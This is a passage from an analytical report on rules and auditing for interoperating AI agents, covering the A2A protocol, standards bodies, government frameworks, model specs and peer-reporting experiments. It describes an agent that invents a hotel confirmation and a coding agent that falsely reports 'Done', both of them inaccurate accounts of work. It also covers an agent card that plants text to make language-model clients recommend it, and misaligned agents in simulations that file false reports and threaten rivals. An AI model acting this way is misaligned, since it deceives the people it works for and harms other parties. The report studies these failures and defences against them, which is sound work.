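The protocol's record-keeping requirements are also weak. The remote agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and the timestamp on each state is optional. Providers can sign their agent cards, but the standard messages and task states have no field for a signature. A client that expects a dispute has to keep its own copy of the record, and the other side can claim that the client edited it.

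The specification also sets no time limit on any state. A remote agent can leave a task in the "working" state for a month, and no log, however long, will show a breach. The same is true of the rule that an agent "eventually yields", since the agent could still yield later.

### A booking that the client refuses

Suppose a travel company's agent, the client, asks another firm's booking agent to reserve a hotel room.

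| Time | Sender | What it sends | State of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Client | Request for a room on Wednesday for up to $200 | None yet |
| 10:00:01 | Booking agent | A new task with an ID | Submitted |
| 10:00:02 | Booking agent | Notice that it has started searching | Working |
| 10:00:20 | Booking agent | Request for approval to pay $180 for a non-refundable room | Authorisation required |
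| 10:01:05 | Client | Refusal of the charge | Authorisation required |
| 10:01:06 | Booking agent | Notice that it will not continue | Rejected |
| 10:02:00 | Client | Request, under the same task ID, to try another hotel | Rejected |
| 10:02:01 | Booking agent | Error, because the task has ended | Rejected |

The client was free to refuse. If it was working on a task for another agent, it could instead have moved that task to "authorisation required", and the request could have gone up the chain until it reached a person. To try another hotel, the client now has to open a new task, though it can refer to the old one.

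An auditor could miss the client's refusal in this trace for two reasons. First, FIPA had a message type for refusing a request, but in A2A the client refuses in its own words, and "We would rather have a refundable rate" could be a refusal or an opening offer. Second, the final state, "rejected", means that the remote agent decided not to do the task, so anyone counting rejections would attribute this one to the booking agent, although the client refused. The specification doesn't fix which state must follow a client's refusal, so the booking agent could also have reported "failed" or asked for new instructions.

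### An invented confirmation

Suppose the client approves the charge, but the booking agent never contacts the hotel. It makes up a confirmation number and reports that the task is complete. Everything it sends still meets the protocol's requirements.

| What the booking agent sends | What the specification requires | Conforms? |
|---|---|---|
| The task, at the start of the stream | The stream begins with the task | Yes |
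| "Working" | A valid state, with the task's ID | Yes |
| An artifact with the text "Confirmation HB-2047" | An ID and at least one part with content | Yes |
| "Completed", then the end of the stream | A valid state, after which the stream closes | Yes |

The booking agent has arguably misused the status "completed", which the specification defines as finished successfully. But the client described the task in free text, and the protocol has no way to turn that description into a test of success. Only the hotel's reservation system, which is outside the exchange, would show that the agent's report was false.

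An agent can falsely report that a task is complete without lying. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to a different branch from the one attached to the user's request, so it had not made the delivery the user asked for. The test results were genuine, and a checker that looked only at them would have accepted the report.

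Several proposals would require evidence before a task can close. *TraceGrant* (2026), a security framework for agents, issues a receipt for an action only after checking the tool, the inputs and the result against a contract. For example, a real booking for Tuesday would fail if the contract specified Wednesday. The agent can't give its final answer until every firm obligation has valid support.

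*TessPay* (2026) holds the payment until the agent proves that it made the outside call. It uses TLSNotary, a method for proving what was exchanged with a web server over an encrypted connection. The booking agent would have to show a real exchange with the hotel's server, which it couldn't do for an invented number. Both schemes reduce opacity, because the booking agent has to let someone else's software observe part of its work. That seems reasonable for a $180 charge, but probably not for every small question one agent asks another.

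### What the test kits check

The A2A project publishes three tools for checking whether software follows the protocol. Its compatibility kit is for developers of A2A libraries. It covers the three formats in which agents can exchange messages, and grades a library from "non-compliant" to "full-featured". The Integration Testing Kit checks the libraries that the project itself maintains in six programming languages. The Inspector is a web page that connects to any agent and shows the raw messages next to a validation report.

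*a2a-compliance* (UltraSkye, 2026) is an independent tool for companies that run agents. It checks an agent's card and its replies to valid and invalid requests, and looks for some common security weaknesses. If a card advertises an optional feature, the tool treats that feature as mandatory, so an agent that advertises push notifications without supporting them fails. This is a modest test of conduct, since it compares what the owner promised with what the agent does.

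None of these tools would catch the invented confirmation, because they don't have access to the hotel's records. UltraSkye's sample agent, a minimal program for trying out the tool, passes 16 checks and gets the top grade with the security checks switched off. A tester could connect the booking agent to a dummy reservation system and compare the agent's confirmations with the bookings recorded there, much as InterUSS inspects what drone providers wrote to their shared index. The agent might still behave differently with real hotels.

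### How many agents use A2A, and how many comply

More than 150 organisations back the protocol, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud services. The announcement also lists production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. The number of backers doesn't show how widely the protocol is used, though, and the announcement gives no count of working agents.

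Public agents are still rare. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The search would have missed agents on private networks and those that clients find through a registry, so it can't show how much companies use A2A internally.

The number of live agents that comply is less certain. UltraSkye writes that A2A's maintainers reported compliance "near zero" among real-world endpoints, and cites an issue in the project's public tracker. Anyone can open an issue there, so the citation doesn't establish that the maintainers found this. UltraSkye also gives no sample size or rate, and it has a reason to stress the problem because it develops compliance software.

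Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer programming interfaces. Of these, 65 served an agent card, and only 10 cards passed every structural check. Some of the 55 that failed may be correct, because the checks appear to rely partly on an older version of the protocol. Lane marks cards down for using a "supportedInterfaces" field, which version 1.0 requires, and for lacking a top-level "url" field, which version 1.0 removed.

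Lane found that 15 of the 65 companies still published their card at an old address. This finding is sounder, since a client following the current specification won't look there. Some owners don't seem to want A2A, as at least two of the ten passing cards lead to MCP servers. Lane concludes that companies use the card as a convenient way to advertise any service for agents. These studies cover only the cards, and nobody has published a reliable figure for how many live agents follow the rules on task states.

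### What a signed card proves

A provider may sign its card so that clients can detect changes. It first puts the card's contents into a standard order and layout, then signs the result with its private key. The client repeats the formatting before it checks the signature. The check fails if someone has changed the address where the client should send its tasks.

Signing is optional, and the specification only recommends that clients verify a signature before they trust a card. Even a fraudulent company can sign its own card correctly. As Ghumare explains, a valid signature shows that the card has not been altered, but the client must decide separately whether to trust the organization behind the key.

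The text of the card can also mislead the client, since many clients are language models that choose an agent by reading its card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found 310 cards and had two people label them. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and included the statement that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for certain requests.

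The researchers also tested whether language models could screen the cards. GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with the human labels, catching 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagging 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged almost half of the benign cards, which would keep many honest agents from getting tasks.

The labels cover only what the cards contain. If a card offers hotel bookings in plain, modest language but its agent invents every confirmation, both the human labellers and the models would probably label the card benign.

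### What counts as a skill

The specification sets stricter rules for the capabilities on an agent's card than for the skills. Capabilities are technical features, such as streaming, and an agent must return a specific error if a client requests one it doesn't support. Skills are the tasks clients want done, such as booking a room. The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and says the agent is "likely to succeed at" them, so an agent that fails at a listed skill has not clearly broken any rule.

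AGNTCY notes that the protocol has no standard field for naming the requested skill, so the remote agent has to infer from the message what the client wants. It suggests an extension in which the client declares the skill, the action and the resource, for example "book-room", "reserve" and "Wednesday". The declaration could narrow what the client was already allowed to request, but not add to it.

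AGNTCY also wants approvals to have a standard form. Each approval would apply to one task, list the permitted actions and have an expiry time. In the booking example, an approval might allow one charge of $180 before 11:00. An auditor could then compare the charge with the approval without interpreting the agents' conversation. Nobody had registered the proposed extension when AGNTCY described it in August, and AGNTCY's own identity service did not yet issue such approvals.

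### Who is responsible after a handoff

If the travel company's agent gives the booking to a broker's agent, which passes it to the booking agent, A2A treats the two handoffs as separate tasks. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) points out that each step is a new request, with the intermediary as the direct caller. The booking agent's records may therefore show only the broker, and the travel company can't list the second task unless the booking agent gives it access. An auditor needs the broker's records to connect the two tasks.

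*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that A2A does not define the legal relationship between the organisations involved. Contracts can define it when companies know each other, but agents may find new partners within seconds by reading their cards. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no production system could identify who is responsible for the final action after several agents have delegated in turn.

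Some proposals would make the chain visible. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* adds signed requests and evidence of the original authority at each step, without changing the core protocol, and tests this on an expense claim that passes between four parties. *AIP* (2026) proposes permissions that each agent can narrow before passing them on, and records of what each agent completed. In *RAILS* (2026), a design for settling disputes in commerce between agents, both sides sign a new obligation at every handoff, so an investigator can trace the obligations from the failed booking back to the travel company.

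A visible chain still doesn't settle who should pay. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility by formula. Each agent has a number α between 0 and 1 for how much of the decision the previous agent handed to it. For every agent except the last, its share is

wⱼ = α₁ × … × αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁)

and the last agent's share is the product of all the α values. Suppose the travel company hands 80% of the decision to the broker, which hands half of its part to the booking agent. The broker's share is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the booking agent's is also 0.4.

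The paper states that the shares always add up to one, but here they add up to 0.8 because the formula leaves out the 0.2 that the travel company kept. The proof works only if the first agent hands over everything. Adding a share of 1 − α₁ for the first agent would correct this. A more serious problem is that an auditor cannot observe that the broker kept "half" of a decision, and after a failure every company would argue for a smaller number.

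*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, offers a more practical rule, in which responsibility for checking work passes up the chain. The broker must verify the booking agent's work and obtain signed proof. The travel company then checks the broker's own work and confirms that the broker verified the booking agent's. Similarly, in a building contract, the main contractor answers to the customer for its subcontractors. The rule also makes auditing easier, because each company only has to show what it accepted from its client and what proof it obtained. The rule is less useful if the broker has no money or can't be identified.

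### Priority and reasons for refusal

A2A has no rule for which client should give way when requests conflict. If two travel companies ask the same booking agent for the last room, no standard field shows which request has priority, and the specification doesn't require the agent to serve the earlier one first. Each client can see only the tasks it has permission to access, so the company that doesn't get the room can't tell whether the agent served a later request before its own. An extension could add a priority level and a tie-break, such as order of arrival, but an auditor would need the booking agent's full log to check whether the agent followed either one.

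Reasons for refusal are optional too. A remote agent must normally explain what it needs when it asks for authorisation, but it can reject a task without a message. Under the specification, if a client asks about a task it isn't allowed to see, the remote agent should not reveal whether the task exists, because the answer could expose another customer's business. A standard list of reasons would therefore need an entry for refusals that the agent can't explain to the client, though the agent could record the real reason for an auditor.

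Industries can add stricter rules to A2A through a profile, without waiting for the protocol itself to change. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, designed a profile for licensing nuclear reactors and built a working pilot. Agents for the applicant and the regulator exchange questions and answers through A2A, and people must approve certain steps. Both sides write to a shared record that allows additions but no deletions. The paper describes message types and tamper-evident artifacts as features of A2A itself, but the core specification requires neither, so a profile would have to make them mandatory. A profile is easier to enforce in reactor licensing than in hotel booking, because the regulator can refuse to deal with any applicant whose agent doesn't follow it.

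## What standards bodies and governments are writing for AI agents

Programs that manage mobile networks were working against each other long before language models could act as agents. One program might tilt an antenna to improve coverage while another turns equipment down to save power. 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks, first standardised ways to coordinate such programs more than a decade ago. In *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) judge that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has since gone further than any other standards body. They use ETSI's documents to describe five kinds of conflict between agents and the remedies for each.

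Their paper is an individual internet draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, not an adopted standard. It dates from June 2026, is meant only as information, and will expire after six months, on 12 December 2026, unless they renew it. They also contribute to ETSI's work, which may help explain why they want the IETF to adopt ETSI's approach.

### Five kinds of conflict

In these networks, an owner gives an agent an "intent", a goal such as keeping the data rate in one cell (the area served by a transmitter) above a certain level. The agent monitors the network and changes its settings to meet the goal.

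| Kind of conflict | Example | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | One intent keeps a cell's throughput below 5 Mbit/s, and another requires more than 8 Mbit/s | Refuse a request, return it to its owner, or apply a priority rule |
| Soft contradiction | One intent sets a minimum bandwidth, and another sets a maximum cost | Weigh the goals against each other, negotiate, or use prices |
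| Action and ordering | Two agents change the same equipment, and the result depends on who goes first | Make the agents take turns, in an order set by priority or policy |
| Impact-level | One agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and a power-saving function undoes the gain | Try the actions together in a simulation, or measure their effects afterwards |
| Intent against non-intent | An agent's plan clashes with a setting that an engineer entered by hand | Restate the setting as an intent, or rank one above the other |

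The two agents editing a hotel booking have an ordering conflict. According to Janz and colleagues, ETSI's specification for automated control loops handles such conflicts by giving each loop a priority attribute and controlling simultaneous access. An auditor could check both from a log. But someone has to assign the priorities, which is much easier for one network operator than for a hotel and a travel company that each consider their own change more important.

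Soft contradictions are the most common kind in operation. One remedy gives each agent's goal a score and picks the joint plan with the highest weighted total:

U(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a)

Here a is a plan, u₁ and u₂ are its scores on the two goals, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Suppose plan A scores 0.9 on bandwidth and 0.3 on cost, while plan B scores 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, B wins 0.65 to 0.60. With weights of 0.6 for bandwidth and 0.4 for cost, A wins 0.66 to 0.64.

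An auditor could repeat this calculation and confirm that the software chose correctly in both cases, but the result depended on the weights. Janz and colleagues warn that such a formula "silently bakes in operational choices". If the agents had different owners, each owner would also have a reason to exaggerate its scores.

### Conflicts that no plan reveals

Janz and colleagues think the kind of conflict often matters less to the choice of remedy than when the conflict becomes visible. Software can detect the clash between 5 and 8 Mbit/s by comparing the two intents before either agent acts. The antenna conflict is much harder to find this way. The two agents change different equipment, and each plan looks sensible on its own, so the clash appears only when both plans take effect.

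Checking the plans is enough for conflicts of the first kind. For the others, which include most soft and impact-level conflicts, Janz and colleagues recommend first trying the actions in a "digital twin", a simulation of the network, and then measuring what happens in the real one.

They give an example in which an operator raises the capacity of a "slice", a part of the network reserved for one type of traffic. Several automated functions respond at different speeds:

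1. The radio function takes capacity from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second.
2. Admission control begins to accept more users under the new, larger quota.
3. The transport function needs seconds or minutes to recompute its routes and queues.

Until the third step finishes, the neighbouring slice is too slow and its users lose throughput. Each function does its own job correctly, so an auditor who checked the functions one at a time would find no breach.

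An operator that had seen this happen could write a new rule, such as "the radio function MUST NOT take capacity from a neighbouring slice until the transport function has confirmed its new settings". The operator could detect breaches of that rule in a log, but the rule would slow every capacity increase, including harmless ones.

Janz and colleagues suggest combining several remedies by default. Fixed limits and prohibitions rule out unacceptable actions, a decision method suited to the conflict chooses among the rest, and a digital twin tests the choice. If something still goes wrong, the network returns to its last working configuration and alerts a person. The fixed limits are the easiest part to audit. An auditor can also confirm that the operator ran the simulation, but Janz and colleagues accept that whether it resembled the real network has to be established case by case.

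Auditing may not be enough to change how agents behave, either. Janz and colleagues cite research, some of it by their co-author Lauri Lovén, on markets in which agents bid for shared resources. When agents stay in a market and learn over many rounds, guarantees proved for a single round no longer hold, and monitoring for cheating does not discourage it. Binding commitments, separation of the market's operator from its participants, and competition between providers do remove the incentive to cheat. These results are about markets, and an audit backed by a penalty may work better than monitoring alone. Still, they are a reason to decide the consequences of a breach at the same time as the method for detecting one.

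### The missing rules between network agents

The IETF's working group on network management operations is developing an architecture for AI agents that run networks, including an interface through which these agents interact. According to Janz and colleagues, the draft covers conflicts between an agent and the network's existing controller, but almost entirely omits conflicts between two agents. They write that an architecture with such an interface but no way to resolve conflicts there leaves out the interesting part of the work.

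They recommend starting with four remedies: a coordinator that decides, weighted goals, negotiation, and fixed permissions and prohibitions. They also want each agent to belong to a "management domain", a part of the network under one authority, which would turn many conflicts into internal ones. This is sensible for a single operator but does little for agents in different domains, which would still need rules for dealing with each other.

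The draft's firmest relevant requirement is that any decision that settles a conflict by changing the network "MUST be auditable after the fact". Janz and colleagues don't specify what the record must contain or which agent should give way. The "MUST" carries little force because nobody has to comply with an individual draft.

### NIST's agent standards initiative

The MASS Code could refer autonomous ships to collision rules that crews already follow. Governments have no such rules for AI agents, and much of their work so far is on identifying agents, securing them and recording what they do.

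The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its programme for AI agents on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The third includes interactions between agents. The programme's web page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), describes research into authentication and identity to enable "secure human-agent and multi-agent interactions", but an interaction can be secure in this sense even if both agents refuse to yield.

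The most detailed early document is a draft concept paper that NIST opened for comment shortly before the launch. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Its questions include how an agent can prove that it has authority for an action, and how to link its actions to a person's approval.

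The paper contains no rules on yielding, deconfliction or refusal. It limits the first phase to agents inside an organisation, where the owner has more control, and leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources". A hotel whose agent deals with an unknown travel company's agent would have to wait for a later phase.

Two of the paper's questions still matter for conduct rules. One is how agents can log their "actions and intent" in a way that others can verify. A tamper-proof log can show what an agent did, but checking its intent is the problem FIPA never solved. The other is whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or change with each task. If the hotel's agent gets a new identity for every booking, an auditor can still catch one late release of a lock but can't easily tell whether the same agent is late every day. The choice of identity system will therefore affect which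 conduct rules auditors can check, so it would help to draft some of those rules first.

*Back to the Future*, an August NIST blog post by two members of the identity project, warns against letting agents use people's passwords or share credentials. It calls for each agent to have its own identifier, tied to the person or system that operates it. With separate identifiers, the log of the hotel that runs forty agents on one set of credentials would show which agent took each action. The post also warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading, so a record of human approval may be weak evidence that anyone considered the action. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

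NIST's other recent work on agents is about security:

- In January, NIST (2026) asked developers and researchers for evidence on agent security, to inform voluntary guidelines.
- NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* includes multi-agent systems among five proposed uses for which it will adapt its catalogue of security controls. The title reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026 that had federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".
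- In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December.

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the initiative's lead office has lost two directors in the past year, one within days of hiring him and another after a few months, and has no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems perform. The identity project belongs to a different NIST centre, and its posts have continued.

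### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) deals directly with agents that have different owners. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote it for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August. The report sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Case from earlier sections |
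|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation controls every agent | The shop that owned both its agent and the checker |
| Federated | Several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules | Drone providers that use a common index |
| Open | No central authority | AI agents that visit public websites |

The cases in the last column show why the tiers matter for conduct rules, though they do not come from the report. A single owner can impose a rule on yielding. In a federated system, the members have to agree on the rule, and they can make compliance a condition of joining. In an open environment, an agent that breaks the rule may never have agreed to any rules, and there may be nobody who can exclude it. The hotel and the travel company are in the federated tier only if the reservation system requires both to accept its rules.

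Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk they cover, and where no existing organisation can. This is useful for writing a standard, because a duty has to be assigned to someone who can carry it out. However, they leave out failures in which a human owner doesn't follow the agreed rules, such as when a hotel exploits the payment exception in the booking rule. An auditor would be very interested in those failures. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the Australian government to anything, so a company can't be in breach of it.

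### What "auditability" means in the Singapore principles

A consensus on AI safety research grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors came from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society in 13 countries. It includes ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, auditability, requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a task.

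Under the accompanying guidance, developers should log an agent's inputs, its tool calls and their results, and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. The companies that deploy the agent should protect these logs against tampering. Separate principles cover traceable identity and resistance to attack.

Under this principle, auditability concerns the records an agent keeps, not the rules it should follow. An investigator with perfect logs from both booking agents could reconstruct how the travel company's change overwrote the hotel's. But without a rule about which agent should have waited, the investigator could not say that either one did anything wrong.

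The guidance also makes whoever runs the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates a group of agents, responsible for keeping the agents' logs consistent across companies. That works when one company hires several agents for a project, but two competitors' agents that meet in a reservation system have no common orchestrator unless the system's operator takes on that role.

The closest the guidance comes to a separate principle on conduct is "multi-agent stability", which concerns failures that arise from interactions between agents. The guidance calls for developers to set rules for how their agents delegate work and share context, but leaves the content of those rules to each developer. Two developers could both follow it and still write incompatible rules, as the two shipping companies did when they chose different distances for giving way.

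### Interaction with other systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they go on the market and, where relevant, to analyse their interaction with other AI systems. The article sets no standard for how the systems should behave toward each other.

The duty will not apply to many agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common uses of agents to the obligations they trigger. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. A customer-service agent that changes orders and pays refunds mainly has to meet transparency requirements, unless it also feeds into decisions about matters such as credit or insurance. The hotel's booking agent would probably be in the second group.

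Even for a high-risk agent, "where relevant" leaves the provider some discretion, and the article doesn't give the provider access to the other side's logs. The Act also divides responsibility on each side. It treats the model and the agent built on it separately, and places different duties on the model's provider, the agent's provider and the company that deploys the agent. An encounter between two agents could therefore involve six companies.

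Legal scholars also criticise the Act more broadly. Nannini and colleagues summarise their argument that it assumes separate products with stable risks and fixed roles for the companies involved, and that these assumptions hold less well when agents adapt, delegate and act through chains of tools. Nannini and colleagues themselves advise providers to start with a complete list of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This list would help an auditor establish which systems the agent was supposed to deal with, but it would be hard to keep complete if the agent finds new agents to work with through their A2A cards.

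European standards bodies are turning the Act's general requirements into technical standards. The drafts cover subjects including logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and risk management, and a related international draft from ISO and IEC covers AI system logging. Nannini and colleagues expect these standards to address agents within those subjects, but they cite The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

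In early 2026, most of the drafts were still confidential, so outsiders could not check them for rules on conduct. The standards bodies aimed to finish them by the end of the year. The EU's AI Office had not yet published guidance specifically about agents, and its help desk described its thinking on them as "only preliminary".

Two IETF groups work on narrower problems. Web Bot Auth deals with identifying web visitors, and AIPREF deals with how they use content. AIPREF's preferences are closer to conduct rules than anything in NIST's concept paper, because they concern what a visitor should do. But they apply between a visitor and a website, so they don't determine which of two visiting agents should go first.

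## Plain-language norms for language-model agents

While standards bodies work on identity and security, the companies that develop language models have published rules of conduct in plain language. These rules apply wherever the model runs, so if the hotel's agent and the travel company's agent both use an OpenAI model, the same document describes how each should act, whichever protocol connects them.

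OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. OpenAI trains its models toward this behaviour but acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. The rules on agents described here are from the edition of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concerned teenage users, false premises and clarity about what a model can do. The notes also mention a few small edits without listing them, but they mention no change to the rules on agents.

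*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and plays a crucial role in their training. Values can guide an agent where no rule applies, but outsiders can't observe them any better than the beliefs in FIPA's definitions, so an auditor also needs specific duties to check the agent against.

### Whose instructions count

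The Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's own messages come next, followed by those of the developer who built the application, then the user's, and finally guidelines that give way to context. Tool outputs, quoted text and attached files have no authority by default. If a hotel's agent writes "release the record now" and the message reaches a travel company's agent as a tool output, the travel company's agent should treat it as information rather than an instruction.

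The developer's software therefore affects how much authority the hotel's agent has. OpenAI also uses the "user" label as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model. If the travel company's developer pastes the hotel's message into a user message without quotation marks, the model may take it for an order from its own user. The model should try to infer where the pasted text begins and ends, but it can make mistakes. An auditor would have to see the label the software gave each message as well as the text.

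Users can also delegate authority without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature probably wants it to follow the instructions in the project's files. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask when an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects. In other cases it should make its best guess and tell the user that it guessed.

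The same document calls for the model to evaluate how trustworthy a counterparty is before using a tool, and to be wary of one that requests information the task doesn't need. The model should also favour approaches that are "minimally disruptive" to its user and to other people. Overwriting the hotel's room change would be hard to reconcile with this rule, but the rule doesn't determine which agent should save first.

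### Which rules an auditor can check

The four conditions for an auditable rule give mixed results when applied to these sentences.

| Rule in the Model Spec | Can an auditor check it from a log? |
|---|---|
| Stop acting when the timer on the task expires, until someone confirms a new scope | Yes, because any later action is a breach |
| Stay within the agreed tools, time and cost | Yes, if someone recorded the limits |
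| Create sub-agents only with explicit authorisation | Yes, if the log includes the instructions |
| Ensure that sub-agents and third parties keep to the same scope and obey stop-work requests | Partly, because "ensure" has no deadline and other companies hold some of the records |
| Treat instructions in tool outputs as information | Partly, because the exceptions depend on what the user probably intended |
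| Evaluate whether a counterparty is trustworthy | No, because the evaluation may leave no mark |
| Prefer the least disruptive approach | No, because nothing defines how much disruption is too much |

The first two rows rely on a record of the agent's scope. OpenAI suggests fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, partly so that the platform can audit the agent. If the travel company's agent may spend up to $200 until 11:00, a change it makes at 11:04 is a breach, even if it had a good reason.

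Stop-work requests are harder because they cross company boundaries. If the travel company's agent has passed the booking to another firm through A2A, that firm's agent only has to try to cancel it. The auditor can check when the first agent forwarded the request, but the first agent cannot guarantee that the work stopped.

The rules that are easiest to check mainly protect the person who gave the agent its task, for example from overspending. The hotel would benefit more from the rule on disruption, which is one of the hardest to check. OpenAI also advises developers to prefer a single agent when several "would contend over the same mutable resource". A company can follow this advice for its own agents, but the hotel and the travel company can't merge theirs.

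### Agents that report each other

If an outside auditor can't watch every interaction, the agents could report breaches. The Model Spec bars a model from appointing itself an enforcer of laws or morality, so someone with authority would have to give the agents the job of reporting.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested peer reporting in three simulated settings. Each agent's prompt contained norms adapted from real policies.

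| Setting | What the agents competed for | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | Votes from 64 simulated users for posts promoting a product | Meta's advertising standards |
| Chatbot services | Votes from five simulated users comparing two answers to the same request | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | Fish from a shared lake, which could collapse if they took too many | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

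The agents were language models, and half of them were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the misaligned agents by giving a model extra training on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. They made others by prompting. In the mildest prompt, they told an agent to win at all costs, and in the harshest, they told it to use the reporting system as a weapon.

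Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting with eight random seeds. In the simplest design, one report immediately removed its target, which earned nothing for the rest of the run.

In marketing and chatbot services, the bad agents with extra training filed false reports against their competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained these agents to abuse a reporting system. Some wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate competitors, and a few tried to threaten other agents or recruit them to file reports.

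The same kind of agent reported mostly real breaches in the fishing setting. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also self-interest. Removing any competitor helps a marketing agent, whereas a fishing agent gains most from removing competitors that overfish. By contrast, the agents told to win at all costs filed so many false reports that the fishing simulation collapsed within three rounds.

A reservation system that suspended an agent after any complaint would give travel companies the same opportunity. Bad agents would probably make up less than half of its users, but even one could file many complaints if complaining had no downside.

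### Making false reports costly

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four designs that check reports before removing anyone. In "Checked", a small language model verifies each report, but a reporter can file another if the model rejects the first. "Backfire" instead removes a reporter whose report is rejected, which deters abuse but punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a lie.

The other two designs keep a reputation for each reporter. In "RepVote", an agent with v accurate reports and f false ones has the reputation

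r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

so a new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for its target, and the system checks the target when the score reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough. After a false report, the newcomer's reputation falls to 1/2, and its next report won't trigger a check unless the target is already under suspicion.

An agent can exploit this formula by mixing false reports with accurate ones. The last design, "EscRepVote", therefore makes each false report cost more than the one before:

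r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where k sets how heavily false reports count. After ten accurate reports and ten false ones, an agent would have a reputation of 0.52 under RepVote. Under EscRepVote with k = 3, it would have 0.07.

The table gives the results for the bad agents with extra training. The score compares correct removals with wrongful ones over the run. Random removal would score 1, and higher is better.

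| Design | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove after any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Ye and Steinhardt report that, at the same rate of correct removals, their best design wrongly removed half the share of good agents that the simplest design did. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Backfire did much better against chatbot agents explicitly told to abuse the system, scoring 6.83 to EscRepVote's 1.83, but its 0.72 in the table is worse than removing agents at random. An operator that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect should prefer EscRepVote.

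Anyone with the list of reports and verdicts can easily audit the reputation rules by repeating the arithmetic. The verdicts are harder to audit because they depend on a language model's judgments, such as whether an advertisement is deceptive.

### What a judge's errors cost

To measure how well each design worked, Ye and Steinhardt had another language model, gpt-5-mini, judge which agents had really broken a norm. It read each agent's last three rounds of actions and labelled the latest one a clear breach, an uncertain case or no breach.

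They compared its verdicts with those of a more expensive judge based on gpt-5.4. The two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the setting, but this doesn't measure accuracy, since both models could make the same mistake. The cheaper judge tended to miss breaches that the other found, so some removals the study counts as wrongful may have been correct.

An error rate of this size matters much more when breaches are rare. The next table shows this with invented figures for 10,000 interactions, 1% of them breaches, and a judge that is equally accurate on breaches and proper conduct.

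| Judge's accuracy | Real breaches flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85 | 1,485 | 5% |
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |

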